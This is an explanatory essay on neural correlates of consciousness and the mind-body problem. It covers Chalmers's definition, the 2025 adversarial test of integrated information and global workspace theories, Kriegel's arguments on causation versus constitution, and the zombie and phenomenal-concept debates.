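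States of consciousness include being conscious or unconscious; being awake, dreaming or hypnotised; and having a particular experience, such as seeing a horizontal line. For particular experiences, Chalmers requires N both to map onto the experience and to represent the same thing. Suppose some neurons went into one arbitrary state when a person saw a horizontal line and another when the line was vertical. Researchers could list the pairs, but they couldn't predict the state for a slanting line. They could predict it if the neurons represented the angles of lines. To find out what a cell represents, researchers usually look for the stimuli that make it fire.

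"Sufficient" means that whenever N is in the state, the person has the experience, though other systems might also be enough. Chalmers means sufficient given the laws of nature, a sense weak enough for both physicalists and dualists to accept. A stricter reading, on which the state could not even conceivably occur without the experience, might leave nothing that qualified. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* notes that "sufficient" has several senses with different implications.

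The requirement that a correlate be minimal excludes irrelevant parts of the brain, but it causes a small difficulty if the brain stores the same information in many copies. Each copy might then be sufficient alone and count as a separate correlate. Chalmers suggests treating the copies as one correlate if they always change together.

Chalmers specifies "conditions C" because N is sufficient only while the rest of the brain is working. If these covered only ordinary circumstances, even the retina might qualify, since what reaches it in daily life usually corresponds to what people see. He therefore includes unusual inputs, such as a different picture for each eye, and small amounts of direct brain stimulation. He excludes brain damage because an injury might cut the connections through which N affects the rest of the brain, and N's activity would then no longer correspond to the experience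 as it had in the healthy brain. He treats studies of damaged brains as indirect evidence for the same reason.

Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, objects that Chalmers defines the correlate as a system rather than a state of a system. People who have never tasted jackfruit may have a neural system that could get into the state for that taste, so by this definition they would have a correlate of an experience they never have. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining the correlate as the state. Fink's other objection is harder to avoid. The definition allows one experience to have several correlates, so two teams with different candidates for pain might both be right, and it is difficult to design an experiment that would decide between them.

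### Why a mismatch is better evidence than a match

Tong, Nakayama and colleagues (1998) report in *Binocular rivalry and visual awareness in human extrastriate cortex* that when subjects went from seeing a house to seeing a face, activity rose in the fusiform face area and fell in the parahippocampal place area.

The face area represents faces and is more active when the subject sees a face, which Kozuch and Kriegel call a content match. They think this match gives researchers a reason to investigate the face area further, but only weakly supports the claim that the area is the basis of the experience, since some other region might match equally well.

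They contrast it with a 1983 study by Semir Zeki, who recorded from single cells in the first visual area of monkeys while the monkeys looked at a patchwork of coloured rectangles. He lit the rectangles with either white light or coloured light, such as red. A tan rectangle under red light reflects much more red than usual, but it still looks tan because the visual system largely compensates for the lighting. The cells did not compensate, and a cell that preferred red fired more when red light fell on a tan patch. So these cells represented red while the monkey presumably saw tan.

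Kozuch and Kriegel conclude that the first visual area is not the basis of the monkey's colour experience:

1. If N is the basis of an experience, N represents what the experience represents.
2. These cells represent red, and the experience is of tan.
3. So these cells are not the basis of the experience.

A mismatch between a brain region and an experience is valid grounds for ruling out that region as the basis of the experience, but a match is always compatible with some other region being the basis. Kozuch and Kriegel therefore recommend using mismatches to rule out candidates until only one is left.

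Each premise can be questioned. Researchers inferred what colour the monkeys saw from human vision, which is very similar, without asking the monkeys to report it. Zeki himself noted that other cells in the same area might follow the colour as people perceive it. Premise 1 is more important, because no experiment established it. In *Are There Neural Correlates of Consciousness?*, Noë and Thompson (2004) call the general idea behind it the isomorphism constraint: the features of an experience must correspond one to one with features of its neural basis. If someone sees a bright patch next to a darker one, something in the neural activity must correspond to each patch and to the difference between them, though it needn't have the same spatial layout. Without such a correspondence, they say, the link between the activity and the experience would be a brute correlation.

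Noë and Thompson describe this reasoning to criticise the search for matches, and they doubt that researchers have found a true match anywhere. In one study they cite, Nikos Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall showed monkeys stripes moving upwards in one eye and downwards in the other, and recorded from cells in a cortical area that responds to movement. Only 22 per cent of the cells changed their activity with the direction the monkey reported seeing. Half of those fired when the monkey saw their preferred direction, and the other half fired when that direction was hidden from it. A region made up of such cells doesn't obviously represent what the monkey sees. If Noë and Thompson are right, strict elimination might leave no candidates, and researchers would have to give up either the constraint or the kind of candidate they have been considering.

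Even if elimination left exactly one candidate, researchers would know which process B is but not how it is related to E. Kozuch and Kriegel point out that the constraint suits naturalistic dualists as well as physicalists, and Chalmers himself proposes a law under which the structure of experience matches the structure of what the brain makes available.

### The adversarial test of 2025

Researchers have recently tested two of the best-known theories of consciousness against each other, integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a network of brain areas, including the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. The theory's proponents call the sudden amplification at the start of the broadcast "ignition".

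*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results of a test of the two theories. Before anyone saw the results, proponents of both theories and neutral researchers agreed on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

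The teams measured brain activity in 256 participants, using blood flow in 120, magnetic fields outside the head in 102, and electrodes already implanted for medical reasons in 34 epilepsy patients. Everyone looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, which faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for two particular targets, but the researchers were interested in the brain activity that went with the other images.

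| Prediction | Integrated information | Global workspace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity shows what a person sees | Mainly the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both regions showed the category, such as face or object. The back showed which way a face was turned, but the prefrontal cortex showed this barely or not at all |
| What happens while the picture stays on | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it goes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back followed the duration. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts in the planned analysis |
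| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for the category, briefly | The planned measure supported neither. An additional measure found brief links with the prefrontal cortex |

Ferrante and colleagues regard the lack of lasting synchrony as the most direct challenge to integrated information theory. They acknowledge that few electrodes were in the early visual areas, where the theory's proponents expected one end of the connection to be. The most serious challenge to global workspace theory is the lack of a second ignition. Experience clearly changes when a blank screen replaces a picture, yet the prefrontal cortex showed no response to the change. The same analysis detected such responses in visual areas, so it could have found them.

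The researchers didn't declare a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. They said they tested the theories' claims about the brain because the mathematical or computational core of each theory is difficult to test directly. Proponents could therefore change a theory's claim about location in the brain and keep its core.

We can learn even less from the results about the relation between B and E. If lasting synchrony had appeared, an identity theorist could have said that the experience is the synchronised activity, and a dualist could have said that the activity gives rise to the experience by a law of nature. Its absence counts equally against both views. If an experience lasts 1.5 seconds and the activity lasts half a second, they can't be identical, by Leibniz's law, but the same measurement also refutes a law on which the experience lasts only as long as the activity.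 Tests like this can reject a proposed correlate, and both sides then have to look for another.

*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for testing the two theories in monkeys and mice. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 37 studies that used electrodes inside human brains and reports that researchers still disagree on whether the correlates include the prefrontal cortex. One reason is that the activity recorded when people see something also includes processes that come before the experience, such as attention, and after it, such as preparing to report.

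Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, conclude from the 2025 test that one result can challenge many theories without telling them apart, because several theories make the same predictions about the same measurements. To decide between two theories, researchers need a measurement on which the theories make conflicting predictions, and the same requirement applies to deciding between identity and causation.

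### Six explanations of one correlation

Kriegel sets out six possible explanations of the correlation between consciousness and its neural correlate and pairs each with a view about mind and brain.

| Explanation of the correlation | View that goes with it |
|---|---|
| B causes E | Naturalistic dualism |
| E causes B | Some non-naturalistic forms of dualism |
| Something else causes both | Some quantum theories of consciousness |
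| B constitutes E | Physicalism |
| E constitutes B | Idealism, on which the physical world exists but ultimately consists of experience |
| Something else constitutes both | Some forms of Russellian monism |

Leibniz's own view also involves a common cause, since he thought God had arranged mind and body in advance so that they would always keep in step. Kriegel remarks that even Leibniz was trying to explain the correlation, unlike researchers who stop at the correlation. The last and less familiar explanation is that two things are made up of the same parts. If the same twelve people made up a village's jury and its choir, the jury and the choir would always be in the same room, although neither caused the other or consisted of the other.

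Identity theory belongs in the fourth row, because Kriegel classes identities such as water being H2O as constitution. The scheme leaves out people who deny that consciousness exists, since they think the brain has nothing to correlate with.

Most of the dispute is between the first and fourth explanations. Kriegel argues that they may be empirically equivalent, meaning they fit all possible data equally well. He says he isn't entirely persuaded, but he finds the case powerful. He considers the two usual ways of telling causation from constitution.

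### Looking for a time lag

A cause usually comes before its effect, and a thing exists at the same time as whatever constitutes it. Someone strikes a match before it lights, but the water in a glass and the H2O that constitutes it are there at the same time. So if a brain state causes an experience, it should come slightly earlier, and if it constitutes the experience, they should be simultaneous. Hohwy relied on this difference when he rejected the causal explanation on the grounds that brain states and experiences occur together.

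Kriegel thinks nobody is in a position to say that experiments can tell identity from causation. He assumes that causes must come before their effects, though some philosophers deny this. He imagines two moments, t1 and t2, separated by exactly the time that a brain state would need to cause an experience. At t1 the brain is in state N1 and the person has experience P1. At t2 the brain is in N2 and the person has P2. A physicalist says that the correlate of P2 is N2, which constitutes it, while a dualist says that the correlate is N1, which caused it. Because N1 normally leads to N2, both regularly go with P2, so the same recordings fit both hypotheses.

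An experimenter could try to tell the two hypotheses apart by letting N1 happen and then preventing N2, but this would work only if experiences could affect the brain directly. On the dualist's hypothesis P2 should still occur, and on the physicalist's it shouldn't. The experimenter would have to learn about P2 from what the person said or did afterwards. If those actions depend on N2 and the brain states that follow it, the person wouldn't report P2 on either hypothesis.

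There is also a problem with the clock. Researchers can't observe when B or E happens without some delay, so what they measure is

measured lag = (t_E − t_B) + (d_E − d_B)

where t_B and t_E are the times at which the brain state and the experience really occur, and d_B and d_E are the delays in detecting them. Suppose the measured lag is 30 milliseconds and d_B is 5 milliseconds. If it takes 35 milliseconds to detect the experience, there is no real lag. If it takes 30, the experience came 5 milliseconds after the brain state.

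Engineers can work out d_B by studying their equipment. But people time their experiences by introspection, so d_E depends on how long introspection takes. Kriegel imagines that neuroscientists have traced the signal all the way to the brain state that underlies introspecting. If that state causes the introspective experience, they must add a further delay, but if it constitutes the experience, there is none to add. So to calculate d_E, researchers would already need to know whether brain states cause or constitute experiences. Michel's way of calibrating measures does not help, because it starts from easy cases in which people agree on the answer, and there is no easy case in which anyone knows the exact lag between a brain state and an experience.

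Kriegel does not say that the problem can never be solved. He mentions a story that Ludwig Wittgenstein thought it was nonsense that people would one day walk on the moon, and takes it as a warning against ruling things out by reasoning alone.

### Looking for a mechanism in between

The other test is to look for intermediate steps. A series of smaller causes, involving phosphorus, sulphur and oxygen, connects striking a match to the flame, but no such series connects a lump of clay to the statue it makes up. So finding a chain of events leading from B to E would suggest causation, while looking hard and finding none would suggest constitution.

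The test fails for the most basic causes. Physicists explain many processes by smaller ones, but eventually they reach processes that no smaller ones explain. In Kriegel's example, one particle, a lepton, absorbs another, a boson, and turns into a neutrino. A law of nature covers this change, but there is no mechanism between the start and the end. Naturalistic dualists such as Chalmers think the link between brains and experiences is basic in the same way, so a failure to find intermediate steps would not count against their view.

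This argument protects only dualists who treat the connection as basic. Someone who thinks that brains produce experiences by an ordinary biological process, as glands produce hormones, would have to predict a chain of steps, and years of failure to find one would be evidence against that view. Kozuch and Kriegel think that many scientists hold something close to it. These scientists take the discovery that brain states cause experiences according to natural laws to support materialism, but philosophers usually classify such a view as dualism. A neuroscientist who says "the brain causes consciousness" may therefore be endorsing a form of dualism, even though he or she would reject that label.

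### Simplicity as a tiebreaker

If the data can't distinguish identity from causation, many physicalists favor identity because it is simpler, since it needs only one kind of property instead of two. Smart argued this way, and those who defend identity as the best explanation still do. Kriegel has several doubts about this argument.

One of his doubts is that choosing between theories that make the same predictions isn't a scientific activity in the usual sense. Laboratories train people to design experiments, not to compare hypotheses that no experiment can separate. His more serious doubt is whether simplicity makes a theory more likely to be true. He quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who thinks it is "surely absurd" to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated. Nobody can check how complex the world is independently of their theories to see whether simpler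 theories tend to fit it.

Scientists seem to use simplicity as a guide to truth. For example, humans and monkeys both have tailbones. The tailbone had to originate only once if they share an ancestor, but twice if they don't. Two independent events are less probable together than either is alone. If one has a probability of 70 per cent and the other 50 per cent, the probability of both is 35 per cent. So biologists have a good reason to prefer the hypothesis with one origin.

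Kriegel points out that the two hypotheses in this reasoning involve the same kinds of things (humans, monkeys and tailbones) and differ in how many times something happened. Physicalists and dualists disagree instead about how many kinds of things there are, and it isn't clear why a world with fewer kinds should be more probable. He adds that dualists use their two kinds of property to explain different facts. They use brain properties to explain what neuroscientists observe and how people behave, and experiences to explain what people find when they introspect.

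The best reply to Kriegel is probably Smart's comparison of dualism with Gosse's view that fossils were created ready-made. If simplicity and the other theoretical virtues never bore on truth, it would be hard to say what was wrong with Gosse's view. But the comparison shows less about dualism than Smart hoped, because Gosse leaves the facts about the rocks unexplained, whereas a naturalistic dualist offers laws to explain why particular experiences go with particular brain states. Explaining the facts well may count in favour of a theory even if positing fewer kinds of thing does not.

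Even if physicalists could show that simplicity matters, it would not be the only consideration. Kozuch and Kriegel compare identity, constitution and causation on several theoretical virtues. Identity requires the fewest things to exist, but causation is the most modest hypothesis because it claims the loosest connection. Which of the three best fits existing beliefs depends on whose beliefs matter, since ordinary people seem inclined towards dualism, while many philosophers have preferred a physicalism that stops short of identity. Kriegel therefore suggests that scientists withhold judgement, and that any choice between the explanations must be philosophical.

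### Causes for scientists and identity for philosophers

Lipton gives a different argument for a similar division of labour, in which scientists look for the causes of experiences and leave the identity question to philosophers. He grants that scientists are usually very good at discovering identities, and that they can often rule one out by finding the two correlated states in different places. This doesn't work for experiences, because nobody can locate a pain in the brain except by assuming that it is wherever its correlate is. Lipton thinks the question of what experiences are resists the normal methods of science.

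The search for causes avoids this difficulty, because causes needn't resemble their effects. Causes can also explain something while leaving a lot unexplained. Lipton's example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, though most of them never do. Smith's syphilis explains why he has paresis and Jones, who never had syphilis, does not. It doesn't explain why Smith has paresis and Doe, who also had syphilis, does not. Similarly, activity in the face area might explain why a subject saw the face rather than the house at a given moment.

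Kriegel's scheme creates a difficulty for this proposal. If "B causes E" goes with dualism and "B constitutes E" goes with physicalism, scientists who look for causes seem to have taken a side before they start. Lipton can avoid this by separating the step from B to E from the causes of B. Whatever causes B also causes E, whether E is B, consists of B or follows from B by a law. Skin damage, nerve signals and earlier brain activity are therefore causes of pain on all three views. Scientists can study these causes without deciding between the views, and can leave the relation between B and E to philosophers.

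Some scientists go further and say that science can provide only correlations. Lipton blames the influence of the logical positivists, who held that a claim's meaning consists in the evidence that would support it. On that view, two theories that fit all the same evidence would not really disagree. He thinks this confuses evidence with what it is evidence for, since physicists have good evidence for atomic interactions that nobody can observe. If he is right, physicalists and dualists may have a real disagreement that no experiment could settle.

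### What would separate the two

Kriegel says he can't think of any tests besides the time lag and the intermediate mechanism. There is a more general reason to expect other tests to fail too. Suppose causal closure holds and experiences, if they are distinct from brain processes, have no physical effects. A physicalist and a dualist who accept both assumptions agree about every physical event, including instrument readings and what people say, and so about every result an experimenter could record.

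The most promising way to break the tie is to find that closure is false. If neurons sometimes fired without a sufficient physical cause, in a way that followed what people felt, dualists who believe in mental causes would have correctly predicted something that physicalists got wrong. Nobody has found such a case. If someone did, physicists might add a new force to their theory, and the argument would start again over whether the force was made of experience. But the two sides would at least have made opposed predictions, as Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige require.

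Finding a chain of events between brain processes and experiences would count against physicalism, since nothing lies between a thing and what constitutes it. It would also count against dualists who think the link between brain and experience is basic.

If an octopus felt exactly the pain that humans feel, but through a different neural process, pain could not be identical with the human process, although each process might still constitute or cause it. But it would be difficult to find out what the octopus felt, and identity theorists could instead identify pain with some broader property that both processes share. Fink thinks neural correlates alone won't tell us how mind and body are related, because people can similarly adjust any sufficiently specific view to fit whatever correlates researchers find.

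## Whether physical facts must entail facts about experience

Physicalists and dualists who agree about every measurement can still disagree about whether anyone has explained pain, because they expect different things of a reductive explanation. Chalmers and Jackson set the most exact standard. They hold that a reductive explanation of something succeeds only if truths about it follow a priori from truths about physics, meaning that someone who grasped the concepts could work them out from the physical truths by reasoning alone. *Transparency and the Explanatory Gap* (Trogdon 2021) describes an explanation that falls short of this standard as leaving open why the thing explained should be true, given the explanation.

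### Deriving water from physics

Chalmers and Jackson use an example to show that the standard doesn't require exact definitions. If it did, it would be hopeless, since nobody has an exact definition of "water" or "life". The example is of a kind made famous by the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but by chance Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he had good reason for it, yet most readers conclude that he didn't know it. They reach this verdict by reasoning alone, although philosophers had failed for forty years to agree on a definition of knowledge.

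Chalmers and Jackson start from four sets of truths:

- P contains every truth of a completed physics about the smallest things, including the laws. They stipulate that nothing in P is mental.
- Q contains every truth about experience. It specifies what it is like to be each conscious subject at each moment, and includes any basic laws that connect experiences with physical states.
- T is a "that's all" statement, which adds that the world contains nothing beyond what the other truths require. Without T, somebody could accept all of physics and still believe in angels.
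- I specifies who and when the person doing the reasoning is, like a "you are here" marker on a map.

They describe the route from these truths to everyday ones in general terms. For water, with one step borrowed from Mehta, in *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps*, it runs as follows:

1. P includes the position, velocity and mass of every particle. Adding these up gives the density, shape and movement of the matter in any region, however large.
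2. The calculation shows that on a certain planet huge numbers of H2O molecules lie in seas and lakes, flow downhill and turn to vapour at 100°C at sea level.
3. P and Q together show how this matter affects the creatures near it. It looks clear to them, feels wet and tastes of almost nothing.
4. I places the reasoner on that planet. Without I, the reasoner might live on "Twin Earth", an imaginary planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the seas and looks and tastes the same.
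5. T excludes any hidden extra substance that does the same things as H2O.
6. Anyone with the concept of water can tell that if a single kind of stuff fills the seas around here, and looks, tastes and behaves like that, then it is water.
7. So water is H2O.

No human being could hold all these truths in mind, but Chalmers and Jackson claim only that the derivation is possible in principle. They imagine a machine with a supercomputer that stores P and does the calculations, a virtual reality device that lets the user have any experience Q describes, and controls that can focus on any place. A user with no other information about the world could find out from the machine that water is H2O. They conclude that the derivation needs nothing beyond the starting truths, because the machine only presents and processes those truths.

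### Experience among the starting truths

The model case of reduction therefore starts from both physics and experience. Chalmers and Jackson include Q because whether something is red or hot arguably depends on what experiences it causes. They think the concepts of water and tiger plausibly depend on appearances too. If truths about experience don't follow from P, T and I, then truths about colour, heat and perhaps water don't follow either. Including Q lets them stay neutral on whether it follows from the rest. If it does, Q was never needed, and if it doesn't, every failure to derive an ordinary truth from physics comes from the failure to derive Q.

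Chalmers and Jackson accept that if facts about experience (Q) don't follow from P, T and I, then scientists have explained water and heat only with the experiences of them set aside, a view they credit to Thomas Nagel and John Searle, among others. An explanation of why water boils or what it consists of can still use Q as a premise. But deriving pain from premises that include Q would be circular, so facts about pain have to follow from P, T and I alone, which even facts about water may not do.

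So it is misleading to say that water passes a test that pain fails. Levine similarly complains that putting Q in the base begs the question against physicalists. In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers agrees that it would if anyone inferred directly from Q's place in the base that experience is fundamental. He argues instead that all truths that don't depend on experience follow from P, T and I. A physicalist who thinks that physics fixes the truths about experience, but that nobody could derive them, has to treat them as the only exception, which Chalmers thinks looks arbitrary.

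The argument has some force, but fewer truths may support it than it seems. If even "water" and "tiger" depend on appearances, the truths that follow from P, T and I are mostly about the shape, mass and movement of large things. These unsurprisingly follow from the position, mass and movement of small things, and they are a narrow sample from which to conclude that everything physical must be derivable.

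### Whether ordinary reductions meet the standard

Block and Stalnaker (1999) argue in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* that ordinary scientific reductions, such as that of water, don't meet the standard either. Polger points out in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* that this matters because some of the best-known arguments against physicalism rely on a contrast between consciousness and cases like water. If the reduction of water doesn't meet the standard, then the fact that a reduction of pain doesn't meet it either fails to show that pain is special.

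Block and Stalnaker imagine a woman who has never heard that water consists of molecules. She receives a complete physical theory and a particle-level description of water boiling. She can't deduce that the water is boiling, because for all she knows she lives on Twin Earth. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only I, the information about her own place in the world. Block and Stalnaker also imagine a non-physical "ghost heat" that exists alongside molecular motion and has all the same effects. P, the physical truths, would still hold, but there would be two kinds of heat. Chalmers and Jackson rule this out with T, the claim that the world contains nothing beyond what the other truths require. Block and Stalnaker object that no physics textbook contains T. Chalmers and Jackson agree, since they never claimed that physics alone was enough.

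Block and Stalnaker raise an objection that is harder to answer. Chemists found that the stones people call jade consist of two different minerals, and people concluded that there are two sorts of jade. Block and Stalnaker think such decisions depend on a preference for simple and conservative descriptions, which people have picked up from the science of their culture. Someone may know what to say about a case without further investigation, but this knowledge still depends partly on past experience, so it isn't a priori.

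Chalmers and Jackson argue that believing the world to be simple does not help to justify such a decision. People can also decide what to say about imaginary worlds that aren't simple. If they reason the same way there, the belief can't be what justifies their decisions, because it would be false in those worlds. If they use the belief only for simple worlds, it adds nothing, because the description of such a world already implies that it is simple.

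This is a good answer if people can tell what their words would apply to in any fully described world. Chalmers and Jackson allow that many concepts are partly indeterminate, and that people sometimes settle a hard case by slightly changing what a word means, but they think such cases are exceptions. Block and Stalnaker could reply that nobody has carried out the full derivation, so it is hard to know how many exceptions there would be.

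Carruthers, in *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'*, grants the standard for the sake of argument but shows how much it depends on T. Someone could fully understand how faster molecules push harder on a container's walls and still suppose that temperature and pressure are separate properties that exist alongside the molecular ones. Only simplicity counts against this. Older accounts of reduction ruled this out by adding the premise that temperature is identical to molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson don't need that premise because T already excludes anything superfluous.

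A physicalist might want to use T for pain as well. Chalmers and Jackson define T as the claim that the world contains only what P requires, and they point out that T is false if pain exists and doesn't follow from P. So someone in pain who accepts T has already assumed that pain follows from physics, which is the point in dispute.

Block and Stalnaker, like Papineau, defend psychophysical identities by saying that identities have no explanations. Chalmers and Jackson accept that it is odd to ask why Twain was Clemens, but maintain that the identity can be deduced. They imagine someone who agrees that Clemens wrote the novels and signed them "Mark Twain", yet denies that Twain ever existed. This person hasn't missed any fact and only refuses to use a name. But if pain is physical state B, they argue, someone could know everything about B and still be unable to deduce the identity. Identities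 like this would be the only ones that can't be deduced, so physicalists who accept them need a reason for the exception.

Block, in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, thinks a physicalist must do more than show that physical facts entail facts about experience. Phenobarbital and diazepam both put people to sleep but have different chemical structures, so "sleeping pill" groups them by their effect rather than by a shared chemical property. Suppose that a human pain and an octopus pain feel alike. One set of physical facts might entail the human's pain and a quite different set the octopus's. Block says that this would still not explain why the two feel alike, and that a physicalist must find a physical similarity that does. Researchers could look for such a similarity, and its absence would count against physicalism even if both pains could be derived from physical facts.

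### From conceivable to possible

Chalmers and Jackson argue together only that physicalism requires facts about experience to be derivable from physical facts. In his own work, Chalmers also argues that no such derivation exists, and concludes that physicalism is false. His best-known argument uses zombies, hypothetical creatures physically identical to conscious human beings but with no experience. A zombie that touches a hot stove pulls its hand away and swears but feels no pain.

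In this argument, let Q be a single truth about experience, such as that someone is in pain. Balog, in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, sets the argument out like this:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Step 3 is uncontroversial, because physicalists hold that the physical facts make up everything else. If so, any world with exactly our physical facts would have our pains too.

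Step 2 needs more care, since some things that seem conceivable are impossible. Reasoning alone can't refute "Water is not H2O", but if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that people who conceive of water not being H2O are misdescribing something possible, namely a world whose seas contain a different liquid, XYZ. If our own world had turned out like that, the sentence would have been true. He therefore defends a more careful principle: for any sentence that reasoning alone can't refute, there is a possible world that would make the sentence true if it turned out to be ours.

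Applied to zombies, the principle gives a possible world in which, if it is the actual world, P is true and nobody is in pain. The misdescription that explains away the water case isn't available for pain, because people pick out pain by how it feels. But there could be a misdescription in P, since something in that world might behave exactly as mass does here and have a different inner nature. That world would then copy only the structure of ours, and the inner natures of things could make the difference between people and zombies. Chalmers mentions this loophole, which leads to Russellian monism. At most, then, the argument shows that either experience is something extra or physicists' descriptions leave out something that matters to experience.

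Some physicalists reject step 1. David Lewis thought that "pain" means whatever plays a certain causal role, so anyone who fully understood P could see that zombies in pain-causing situations are in pain. Balog also puts Jackson's later work in this group, so Jackson, one of the two philosophers who set the standard, came to think that experience meets it. These physicalists have to explain why zombies seem conceivable to so many people.

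The standard response among materialist philosophers of mind, according to Papineau, is to reject step 2. He denies that what people can conceive has anything to do with what is possible, and uses his own father, Owen, as an example. If Kripke is right that nobody could have had different parents, Owen is necessarily Papineau's father, but a stranger couldn't work this out by reasoning alone. Chalmers answers that the stranger can work out by reasoning that nobody could have had different parents, and the necessity follows once the stranger also knows who the father was. A physicalist can say the same of pain. We can work out by reasoning that if pain is B then it is necessarily B, and scientists supply the fact that it is B. But as Chalmers says, the identity itself would then have no explanation.

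### Purely physical minds

Balog objects to the argument's conclusion that if anybody feels anything, physicalism is false. Each step is supposed to be knowable by reasoning alone, if it is knowable at all, and so is the conclusion. Reasoning alone would therefore show that no purely physical being could be conscious. But there seems to be no contradiction in supposing that a being is entirely physical and that its pain is one of its brain processes.

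Keith Frankish mirrors the zombie argument by imagining anti-zombies, which are purely physical beings that are conscious. If anti-zombies are conceivable, and whatever is conceivable is possible, as the zombie argument assumes, then there is a possible world in which the physical facts alone make someone conscious. Physical facts that are enough for consciousness in one world are enough in every world, so zombies are impossible.

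Chalmers can answer that there are two kinds of conceivability. A situation is negatively conceivable if nobody can rule it out a priori, and positively conceivable if somebody can form a clear conception of it. He now bases the zombie argument on positive conceivability. Most people can easily picture a zombie's life as a blank, but it is less clear that anyone can positively conceive of a brain process being pain, rather than just failing to notice a contradiction. Balog leaves open whether purely physical minds are positively conceivable, and doesn't claim to refute Chalmers's principle. She thinks physicalists should instead explain why the principle would fail for experience and perhaps for nothing else.

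### Two ways of thinking about one state

The usual explanation of the gap appeals to phenomenal concepts, which people acquire by having the relevant experiences. Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has lived in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Many physicalists accept that she learns something but deny that she learns about a new property. They think she acquires a new way of thinking about a brain state that she already knew under its scientific name. On this view, the gap is between two ways of thinking about the same brain state.

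Papineau developed a version in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002). To think about an experience in this way, a person must be able to notice it when it happens and recreate it in imagination afterwards. The person can then form a term with the structure "the experience: —" and fill the blank with the experience itself or an imagined copy, much as a writer mentions a word by putting it between quotation marks.

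This would explain Mary's position. In the room she could describe the state sighted people are in when they see tomatoes, but she could not fill the blank because she had never had the experience and couldn't imagine it. It would also explain why a derivation fails. The concept of water is connected to other concepts, such as seas and drinking, so a full physical description can show that something fits it. The blank contains an experience and no description, so a physical description has nothing to match. Someone can therefore think "B is happening, but not *this*" without contradiction, even if B and *this* are the same state.

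Balog defends a similar account, on which the thought "I am in pain", when the person is in pain, is partly made up of the pain. A thought about water, by contrast, contains no water. She argues that the pain's presence in the thought explains how we can grasp pain directly, not as the cause of something else, and still know something substantial about it, namely how it feels. A physicalist can then accept that conceivability is a guide to possibility for things like water and tigers, and expect it to fail for experience. This would answer Chalmers's charge that the exception is arbitrary.

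### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers (2006) argues in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* that no theory of this kind can work. Let C be whatever special feature a physicalist attributes to our concepts of experience. For the strategy to succeed, people must have C, C must explain our situation with regard to consciousness, and physical facts must explain C. By our situation he means what we believe about our experiences, whether those beliefs are true, and whether they amount to knowledge. He assumes only that zombies are conceivable, which physicalists who use the strategy usually grant, not that they are possible.

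He then asks whether anyone can conceive of a physical duplicate of us that lacks C. If someone can, the physical facts leave open whether a creature has C, just as they seemed to leave open whether it has experiences. The physicalist has then replaced the gap between physical facts and experience with one between physical facts and C.

Suppose instead that nobody can conceive of such a duplicate. Then zombies have C, but Chalmers thinks they don't share our situation. When Zombie Mary leaves her room, she gains the ability to sort red things from green ones and may think "I am in this state now", but she learns nothing about what seeing red is like, because for her it isn't like anything. She has C but lacks the knowledge C was meant to explain, so C doesn't explain it.

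If S stands for our situation, the argument in short is:

1. A physical duplicate of us that lacks S is conceivable.
2. In that case, either a physical duplicate that lacks C is conceivable, or a creature with C that lacks S is conceivable.
3. If a physical duplicate that lacks C is conceivable, the physical facts don't explain C.
4. If a creature with C that lacks S is conceivable, C doesn't explain S.
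5. So either the physical facts don't explain C, or C doesn't explain S.

Step 2 holds because the duplicate in step 1 either has C or doesn't. Steps 3 and 4 depend on the same standard as before, that an explanation should rule out every conceivable case in which the facts it cites hold but the thing it explains is absent.

Chalmers supports step 1 by imagining a debate between two zombies. One says that they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function, and the other denies it. If two humans had the same debate, dualists and most physicalists would side with the one who believes in consciousness. Chalmers says that in the zombies' debate, the one who denies it seems to be right. So some of our beliefs about experience are true while the zombies' matching beliefs are false.

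The dilemma for the quotational theory depends on what fills the blank. Suppose an engineer builds a system in which a neural state N can fill the blank, and then replaces N with another state that has the same causes and effects but a different inner nature. The system would think and report exactly as before. Chalmers infers that it never knew anything about N's own character, only that it was in "this state". If the theory starts from the premise that an experience fills the blank, the system might well know what its state is like, but the theory then assumes consciousness instead of explaining it.

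### How physicalists answer

Papineau accepts that a creature without experiences could have the same kind of concepts as we do, but denies that it would be worse off. According to Chalmers, Papineau suggests that the concepts of a silicon duplicate of a human being would refer to its own states and give it knowledge of them, as ours do. Chalmers replies that this creature has something just as good as consciousness, whereas people who conceive of a zombie imagine a creature with nothing in place of consciousness.

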